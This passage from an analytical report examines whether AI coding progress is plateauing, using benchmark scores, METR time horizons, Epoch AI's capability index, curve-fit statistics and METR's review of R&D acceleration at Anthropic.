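MirrorCode isn't free of contamination either, because its target programs are open source and models have probably trained on their code. Epoch AI checked for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to have memorised. It concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them. For the public leaderboard, models must also write each program in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada, and having memorised the original probably helps less in Ada.

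Other recent tests also leave room at the top. In July 2026 Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reported a new best score of 29.1%, up from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. This score counts only solutions that also meet standards of design. Without those standards GPT-5.5 led with 56.8%, but with them it fell to 15.9%. Whether a test has room left can therefore depend as much on how strictly it is graded as on the tasks. (Maintainers' verdicts on solutions that pass ordinary tests show a similar gap.)

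FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, uses 48 published computer science papers. Its developers delete the code for each paper's main contribution and give an agent five hours to write a better replacement. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22. With only 48 tasks, each score has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so small gains by later models will be hard to detect.

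| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | about 30%, mid-2025 models (estimate) | 56%, June 2026 |
| Senior SWE-Bench | 25.0%, previous leader | 29.1%, July 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5%, October 2026 | 49.1%, November 2026 |
| FrontierCS 2 | none | 58%, December 2026 |

None of these tests shows a flat stretch, but only MirrorCode allows a comparison over a full year, and its starting point is an estimate. To track progress over longer periods, researchers use scales that combine benchmarks, such as the ECI.

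### When a flat score is evidence of a plateau

A flat score shows that newer models solve no more of a benchmark's tasks than older ones did under the same conditions. Whether their ability has stopped growing depends mainly on why they fail the remaining tasks, and the most direct way to check is to examine those failures, as OpenAI did. The flat score is almost no evidence about the models' ability if most of the unsolved tasks are faulty, but a plateau becomes a serious possibility if the tasks are sound and the best models still fail them.

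Scores also depend on the spending limit. Epoch AI notes that many coding benchmarks allow only about $1 to $10 per attempt, even for work that would take a person weeks. One of the largest MirrorCode tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. A low limit may stop a model before it finishes a task it could otherwise complete, keeping scores flat until the limit rises or models get cheaper to run.

MirrorCode's hardest programs would be a fairly good test for a plateau. The original program shows exactly what the new one must do, so vague descriptions can't explain a failure, and memorised code could only raise scores. If several new generations of models from different developers kept failing on these programs despite ample budgets, it would be difficult to attribute the failures to flaws in the benchmark.

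A pass-or-fail score can miss progress on very hard tasks. MirrorCode counts a program as solved only if it passes every test. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure, although Epoch AI considers them nearly perfect. A model that went from passing half of a program's tests to passing all but one would still score zero on that program. It makes sense to check whether the share of tests passed has also stopped rising before treating a flat line near the bottom of the scale as a plateau.

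## Task length and combined capability indices

METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's ECI can measure progress after individual coding benchmarks saturate. Both were still rising quickly in November 2026. Their direction is much more certain than their exact values, and both mostly reflect tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### How METR measures task length

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean. Models then attempt the same tasks as agents, six times each, and a program scores the results.

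For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. The constants α and β come from the fit, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

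t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. The formula gives it a 65% chance on a one-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon, a measure METR also publishes, is 24 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, when its measured horizon was about 2.3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

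A task must also be hard to divide to count as long. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many agents could work on them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

### The trend up to November 2026

METR's original results, from March 2025, showed the horizon of frontier models doubling about every seven months since 2019. A January 2026 revision, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The last two columns convert the doubling times into yearly growth.

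| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, old tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so both figures in the top row use the same estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Among retested models, estimated horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones. They fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A new set of tasks can therefore make progress look considerably faster, and another revision could just as easily make it look slower.

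The revised test soon ran short of long tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian report that the series ended with that model. The chart would have shown no new highs over the summer, even though scores on other coding tests were still climbing. METR also leaves out some models, and by then it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A gap in the series is therefore not evidence of a pause.

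*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's next update on November 20, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

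A rough check gives a similar pace. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours in the January revision. Going from there to a 40-hour week takes 2.9 doublings, so getting there in under a year requires one about every four months or less.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models released since 2024. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the tasks have changed again, and January's change alone moved the same figure by 20 days. One forecaster expected the doubling time to return to seven months as reinforcement learning took up more of the computing budget, but that much larger slowdown had not happened by November 2026.

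### Weaker results on work that needs judgment

The November update also covers work that a program can't easily grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its research, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

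Models made some progress at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". But the update includes only a few such tasks, so it is hard to estimate how fast models are improving at them.

METR had found a similar weakness in earlier work, where agents did worse on messier tasks and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even larger gap in companies' internal records, where horizons at 80% success are 33 to 41 times shorter than estimates based on METR's data.

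Reinforcement learning probably explains part of this difference, since it works best where a program can check the answer. In programming, tests can check whether a function returns the right value, but they can't easily check whether a programmer chose a sensible design or solved the right problem. Progress in design could level off while the measured horizon kept rising, and a chart based mainly on checkable tasks would not show the plateau.

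### How precise the horizons are

The estimates are least certain for the longest tasks. When METR revised its test in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Faisal reports that most human times in the November test are estimates too.

The table shows how the uncertainty has grown. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the others come from METR.

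| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The top of the range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is more than 12 times the bottom. With a doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers 13 months of progress, so the horizon of a single new model can't show whether progress has sped up or stalled.

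Comparisons between models are more reliable than these intervals suggest. The intervals account for how much results might differ on a new set of tasks, but METR tests the models on largely the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be unusually easy, every model's measured horizon will be too long, but the trend may change very little.

Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) found that even a few failures on easy tasks flatten its fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public made little difference for most models but cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%.

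These large corrections to the number of hours shift the timeline only slightly. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the true horizon would reach an estimate that is 40% too long in less than three months.

### Whether human time is a good measure of difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a curve that could bend:

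ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty and is the same for every model. A fuller version also allows each task to be harder or easier than its length suggests. The new versions predicted results held back from the fit better than METR's did.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

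Going from 2 minutes to 30 takes 3.9 doublings, which would count as about two years of progress at the long-run pace. Frontier models crossed this stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so the chart probably exaggerates how much they improved in those years. All the later horizons are above 30 minutes, where human time is a better guide. The recent speed-up may therefore be larger than it looks, because people compare it with an earlier period when progress was probably slower than the chart shows.

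Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that 29% of the tasks have no valid human completion time, usually because too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate. They recommend repeating these checks whenever METR adds longer tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human times. METR treats each time as exact, even if it comes from a few successful attempts or a guess. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

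The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. Errors that affect all tasks equally don't change it. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, but the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same.

An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR measured, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the measured one. But METR thinks its human times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project, because the people it hires start with little background.

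*How to game the METR plot* argues that the logistic formula almost guarantees steady exponential growth, because a new model only has to solve one more task to stay on the trend. It also points out that METR mostly adds models it expects to extend the frontier, and that developers are trying to improve at the kinds of tasks METR uses.

The formula can exaggerate small gains, especially where there are few long tasks, but it can't create growth on its own. The fit doesn't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so if new models stopped solving additional tasks, the horizon would stay flat. The choice of models is a bigger problem for detecting a plateau. If METR skipped models that looked unlikely to set a record, a real plateau might appear only as a lack of new points.

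METR had seen no such levelling when it explained why it does not fit an S-shaped curve to the same data.

### How the ECI links different benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It draws on item-response theory, a set of statistical methods for estimating people's ability and the difficulty of test questions from the same answers. For benchmarks, the usual formula is

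expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The fitting program looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best match all the known scores at once.

In this invented example, an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a new one 160, and a is 0.1 for both.

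| Model's capability | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 73% | 12% |
| 155 | 92% | 38% |
| 170 | 98% | 73% |

The three models are 15 points apart. The last 15 points raise the score by only six percentage points on the old benchmark, but by 35 on the new one.

Suppose the weakest model took only the old benchmark, the strongest took only the new one, and the middle model took both. The middle model's 92% on the old benchmark puts it 25 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and its 38% on the new one puts it 5 points below that one's difficulty, so the new benchmark is 30 points harder. The strongest model's score on the new benchmark then places it on the same scale as the weakest. Epoch AI can therefore stop using a saturated benchmark without restarting the series, as long as enough models have taken both the old benchmark and its replacement.

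Errors can also pass through these links. If the middle model had memorised answers to the old benchmark, its score there would be too high. The new benchmark would then seem harder than it is, which would inflate the estimates for later models. Linking benchmarks solves saturation, but it doesn't remove contamination or faulty tests.

By Epoch AI's count, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released later that month, roughly matched that score. The five-point gain equals a little over four months of progress at the earlier rate.

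Epoch AI has also tested whether progress sped up after developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no clear acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark where models can't use external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier scores for comparison. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

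### What a point on the ECI is worth

Unlike a time horizon, the ECI has no familiar unit, because nothing outside the benchmarks fixes the size of its points. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling every capability and difficulty and halving a. So it is meaningless to say that a model at 174 is 3% more capable than one at 169.

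*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. A rise from 160 to 170 on a capability index may bring a larger or smaller improvement in programming than a rise from 130 to 140. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in the time horizon is an example of such uneven units.

This affects claims of a slowdown more than claims of a plateau. If the best score rises from 150 to 160 and then to 165, the gain has halved on this scale, but the real gain may be unchanged if points represent more improvement higher up. If the score stays at 165 for several generations, rescaling would still show no gain on the benchmarks, though the models might be improving at something the benchmarks leave out.

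Likewise, a steady gain of 14 points a year does not show that useful ability is growing linearly or exponentially. Finding out what the points mean in practice requires comparing them with an outside result, such as task length or finished work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the two models at the top of the ECI still fell short on Epoch AI's own work tasks, judged by its standard for employees.

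### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

Public scores cover only the models that developers release or let others test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, also draws on internal models. METR reviewed benchmark and training data and interviewed staff between August and October. It tracked progress mainly with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

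The AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other calculation methods gave figures from 1.1, a small acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

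The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it was about 1.7 before the newest internal models were available and 1.9 after. With public models alone, someone could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. A developer may also keep its best model private while its public models stop improving, so a flat public record might reflect a decision about releases rather than a lack of progress.

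A jump combined with a smaller acceleration may also fit the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Claude Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, matches the data quite well. If so, part of the past year's gain came from a step that may not recur, and projecting the full 1.9-fold pace would overestimate future gains.

EconoTimes also reports METR's warnings that models may be overfitted to the benchmarks and that Anthropic's earlier progress was comparatively slow. The slow start makes later growth look faster and may help explain why the doubling is hard to see in the public index. Epoch AI describes the best scores from all developers with a single rate of about 14 points a year, over a period that includes most of Anthropic's faster year. The two indices use different models, and their points may not be the same size,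 so they don't necessarily disagree.

METR guesses, without decisive evidence, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from the two estimates together that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR found that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, and it found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training work on their own.

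Doubling overall progress would take much more than doubling researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Capability depends on both computing power and the efficiency of training methods. If each used to contribute half of all progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, this threefold speedup takes about nine times as much labour.

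Cotra puts the plausible range at four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff estimated a speed-up of as much as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight because staff had not thought about them for long. Cotra's argument also implies that AI's contribution must keep growing to sustain the faster pace. If it stopped growing, progress would gradually slow, even without a data shortage.

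Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. Cotra says the removed material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, and Mowshowitz says it includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. The bottleneck analysis would be especially useful for judging a plateau claim, since it might show whether Anthropic is short of data. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which depended on evidence it had to leave out.

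## Curve fits and how soon they could reveal a plateau

METR's time horizons fit an exponential curve well, but an S-curve, which rises and then levels off, looks almost the same until it starts to bend. The best-known S-curve fitted to METR's data put the bend in June 2025, and later models have far exceeded the ceiling it implies. Horizon estimates are also so imprecise that a complete stop in progress would take about seven months to show.

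### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

An S-curve for the time horizon h at time t has the formula

h(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here γ is the ceiling and k sets the early growth rate. The horizon gains the most hours per month at the inflection, t₀, when it is exactly half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the formula is very close to γ·e^(k(t − t₀)), an exponential with a doubling time of ln 2 / k.

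Doubling a logistic curve's ceiling and moving its inflection point one doubling time later leaves its early exponential growth unchanged. Early data therefore fit a low ceiling reached soon about as well as a high ceiling reached later.

| Time relative to the inflection | S-curve as a share of the exponential | Share of the ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3 doubling times before | 89% | 11% |
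| 1 doubling time before | 67% | 33% |
| At the inflection | 50% | 50% |
| 1 doubling time after | 33% | 67% |
| 3 doubling times after | 11% | 89% |

Three doubling times before the inflection, an exponential and a logistic S-curve differ by only 11%, while METR's uncertainty interval for a single model usually spans a factor of about three or more. METR gives this as a reason not to fit an S-curve, since small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

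Whether an S-curve has an inflection also depends on the scale. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon because the logarithm rises in a roughly straight line. On that scale, an S-curve flattens from the start, with no inflection. Its growth rate is k(1 − h/γ), where h is the horizon and γ is the ceiling. The rate has therefore already fallen by half when the horizon reaches half the ceiling, which is where the inflection appears on an ordinary scale. If that inflection came in mid-2025, doubling times should have been getting longer well before then.

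### An S-curve with its bend in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted this curve to METR's original horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their fit puts the inflection on June 6, 2025. METR had reported that its own S-curve fit put the inflection far in the future, but Ge and colleagues object that METR gave no figures to support this. They consider continued exponential growth plausible too, but aim to show that forecasts of it are fragile.

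The date of the inflection implies a ceiling, which is twice the horizon on that date. On the original tasks, METR measured a horizon of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The horizon at the inflection in early June was therefore around 103 minutes, which puts the ceiling at about 3.4 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded this ceiling on the same tasks, at 4.8 hours. METR published that result in December 2025, before Ge and colleagues' paper came out, but the paper's data don't include it. The confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 21 hours, so the result isn't decisive.

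Later measurements use different tasks, so the ceiling needs adjusting. METR's January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the largest increase for any model it retested. Raising the ceiling by the same amount gives about 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a work week, according to Faisal, or more than seven times the adjusted ceiling. METR changed the tasks again for that measurement, but new tasks alone seem unlikely to explain such a large difference.

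### Why the fit put the bend so early

Ge and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest squared error in the horizon itself, measured in minutes, whereas METR fits a straight line to the horizon's logarithm. The newest models largely determine the curve when errors are squared in minutes. A 20% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon is about 35 minutes, or about 1,200 when squared. A 20% error on GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon is about 1.1 minutes, or about 1.2 when squared. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally.

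The S-curve can therefore be badly wrong about older models while adding almost nothing to its total error. A curve with a ceiling of 3.4 hours and an inflection in June 2025 that passes through the newest model's 173 minutes doubles about every 70 days in its early part. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four seconds in March 2023, which is some 80 times too short but only about five minutes off.

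Each method is defensible. Someone who cares about hours of work may want to give the newest models the most weight. But the claim that growth has been exponential since 2019 covers the whole period, and a curve that misses GPT-4 by a factor of 80 describes that period poorly.

Ge and colleagues compare five fits by their mean squared error. They don't state the unit, but the size of the errors only makes sense in minutes. The last column gives the square root of each, which is roughly the typical error.

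| Fit | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning S-curves combined | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning splines (flexible curves) combined | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning exponentials combined | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve comes out best partly because it is the only one fitted to minimise this error. METR's line was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm, and the combined curves were fitted to predict which tasks each model solves. The single S-curve also has three adjustable constants to the exponential's two, and every fit was judged on the same 15 models used to make it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair for these reasons. The single S-curve has failed a better test, which is to predict the results of models released afterwards.

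### Growth from stacked S-curves

Their second model is more interesting because it suggests why growth might look exponential and then stop. It treats the horizon as a product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

The base capability b comes from pre-training and ordinary post-training, and r is the contribution of reasoning. Both follow S-curves between 0 and 1, with r set to zero for models that don't reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. Ge and colleagues estimated that base capability passed its inflection point on November 21, 2024, and projected that reasoning would pass its own on June 6, 2026. In their account, gains from larger models and more data were fading when reasoning arrived and sustained the overall trend.

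This version predicted much the same horizons as METR's exponential until about July 2026, and a plateau soon afterwards. Its ceiling is higher than the single curve's. At the reasoning inflection in June 2026, r is one half, so further gains in reasoning could at most double the horizon. Base capability was already more than halfway to its limit, so it could at most double the horizon again. The ceiling is therefore less than four times the horizon predicted for June. If METR's original trend continued from 173 minutes in November 2025, the June horizon would be about 5.8 hours and the ceiling less than 23 hours.

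GPT-6 Astra's work-week result is also above 23 hours, but by less than one doubling, and the tasks have changed twice. The later results are therefore weaker evidence against the second model than against the first. But the true ceiling is probably well below 23 hours, because base capability should have been close to its limit by mid-2026.

The split between base capability and reasoning is uncertain because nearly all the leading models in the data after October 2024 are reasoning models. If their underlying base models kept improving, the fit could easily count those gains as reasoning gains, and the estimated inflection in base capability would be too early.

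Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler product of n S-curves with evenly spaced inflections:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − nα)

Here σ(x) is the standard S-curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the spacing α is at least 2. Before x = 0, f grows roughly like e^(nx). After that, it keeps growing quickly, but at a falling rate, as the curves pass their inflection points one by one. Once the last curve has passed its inflection point, f is between ¼ and 1, so it can at most quadruple from there.

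The result follows because the growth rates of multiplied quantities add up. Each curve contributes a rate of about 1 before its inflection and almost nothing well after it. With five curves, the total rate falls from about 5 to 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0. Someone watching early on would see fast growth and could easily expect it to continue.

But the growth of a product like this can only slow down, whereas the horizons have grown faster since 2024, even on the original tasks. The theorem can't account for this speed-up, but the formula with base capability and reasoning can, because the "1 +" lets a new technology contribute almost nothing at first and then produce a burst of growth.

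Even so, growth may depend on developers continuing to find new methods. If each method eventually multiplies the horizon by ten and developers find a new one every year, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, and the chart looks exponential even though every method levels off. If developers stop finding new methods, the existing ones keep the trend going for a while before it flattens. Expanding reinforcement learning cheaply, which developers can do only once, may be one such method.

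A curve fitted to past horizons can't predict whether the next method will arrive. Ge and colleagues say that predicting that takes knowledge of the field. The best recent evidence may come from inside the AI companies. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's review of Anthropic found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but the supporting analysis isn't public.

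### How long a stop could go unnoticed

Even if no fit can predict a plateau reliably, a forecaster can still estimate how soon the measurements would reveal one, which depends on how precise each horizon is. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a range of 3.64 doublings. A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.93 doublings.

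Suppose that the horizon had been doubling every 3.6 months, that this pace was known exactly, and that progress then stopped. After m months, the best new model would be m/3.6 doublings below the trend. The gap would reach two standard errors, or 1.86 doublings, after 6.7 months. More generally,

months until the gap is two standard errors = 2 × s × T / (1 − q)

where s is the standard error in doublings, T is the old doubling time in months and q is the share of the old pace that remains. If the pace halves, q is 0.5 and the wait doubles to 13.4 months.

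These times give only an even chance of detection, because random error puts half of the measurements above the expected value. The table's last column shows how long it takes for a single new measurement to have an 80% chance of falling at least two standard errors below the trend.

| Change in progress | Expected gap reaches two standard errors | 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 7 months | 9 months |
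| Pace halves | 13 months | 19 months |
| Pace falls by a quarter | 27 months | 38 months |

If the pace halved, the time horizon would double every 7.2 months, close to METR's original long-run pace. If that slowdown had begun in June 2026, a single horizon measurement would probably not reveal it until well into 2027 or later. The METR update of November 2026 is therefore much stronger evidence against a long-running stop than against a recent, moderate slowdown.

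The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is also lopsided, extending 2.5 doublings above the central estimate of 12 hours but only 1.2 below it. The top matters more for a suspected stop, because it determines whether the true horizon could still be on the trend. The trend would take almost nine months to rise from 12 hours to the top of the interval, 66 hours, so a more careful estimate of the wait is nine months for a stop in growth and 18 for a halving of the growth rate.

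A stop would be harder to detect if growth before it had been slower. At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, a complete stop would take 13 months to detect at the same threshold of two standard errors.

The same calculation applies to an S-curve, which bends gradually. If the early doubling time is 3.6 months, the curve falls two standard errors below the exponential about five months after its inflection. By then the horizon is at 72% of its ceiling. With measurements this imprecise, researchers can confirm an S-curve only when most of the rise is over.

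### What would shorten or lengthen the wait

Adding more long tasks could reveal a plateau much sooner. When METR's January revision roughly doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, the standard error for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from about 0.90 to 0.54 doublings. That would cut the time needed to detect a complete stop from 6.5 months to less than four.

The improvement didn't last. Cotra reports that METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. That left only five it never solved, so the test gave little information about how much further its ability went. METR has to keep adding harder tasks just to maintain precision.

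Errors in the human times matter less. The 14% wider intervals that ErnestScribbler found would lengthen the wait from 6.7 to 7.6 months. Uncertainty about the earlier pace adds even less over such a short period. METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2023 had an interval from 107 to 161 days, which adds an error of about 0.2 doublings over seven months.

Measuring several models also helps, if their errors are independent. Averaging four models halves the standard error, which would cut the time needed to detect a complete stop to 3.3 months if all four came out at the end of that period. But developers don't release models all at once. If the four came out at even intervals after the stop, the earlier ones would have fallen less far behind the trend, and a simple average would take about 5.3 months to show the gap.

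The models also share errors because they attempt the same tasks. If half of the variance comes from these shared errors, testing more new models cannot bring the standard error below about 0.66 doublings, or the wait below 4.7 months. The shared errors largely cancel out if the earlier models were tested on the same tasks, so there is good reason to retest some of them whenever the tasks change.

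Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. Even if progress stays on trend, about one measurement in 44 will fall more than two standard errors below the trend by chance. With ten independent measurements, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%. A second low result from a different developer would be much more convincing than the first.

Uneven release dates can make steady progress look as if it has stopped. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months after Claude Opus 4.5, and its measured horizon was 1.2 doublings longer. At the long-run pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the gain would have been only 0.7 doublings. If both measurements are accurate, the next 1.7 months could have passed with no gain and the long-run pace would still have held.

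METR's schedule adds to the wait, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and sometimes publishes much later. More than six months passed between its May 2026 measurement of Claude Mythos and the update by Kinniment and colleagues. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have more than tripled in that time. If progress had stopped in May, the time-horizon chart would not have shown it until November, however precise the tests were. Benchmarks with more frequent results, and the ECI, could have shown it earlier.

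Longer tasks may also be harder or easier for models than their length suggests. Difficulty rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans need, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that this pattern may not hold for new tasks. If difficulty rises steeply beyond, say, 40 hours, time horizons would grow little even as models steadily improved, and the chart would show a false plateau. The researchers also plot estimates of each model's underlying ability alongside the horizons, which would help reveal that the plateau was false.

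A curve fit could also miss a real slowdown. Cotra points out that people can usually divide a month-long software project into smaller pieces, while an hour of debugging is much harder to split. If AI agents can divide long projects this way, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might need only slightly more ability to handle much longer ones. She doubts this will fully work, but to the extent that it does, the time horizon could keep rising quickly after the underlying gains had slowed.

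## Results from real software work

AI agents do much worse on real software work than their benchmark scores suggest, but they have been improving at it too. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help doubled between March and October 2026. A widely discussed claim that real-world coding ability had stopped improving is based on only five models, the newest from September 2025.

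### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed the tests

METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of SWE-bench Verified's 12 projects to see how many of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests would satisfy a real project. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted each pull request or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

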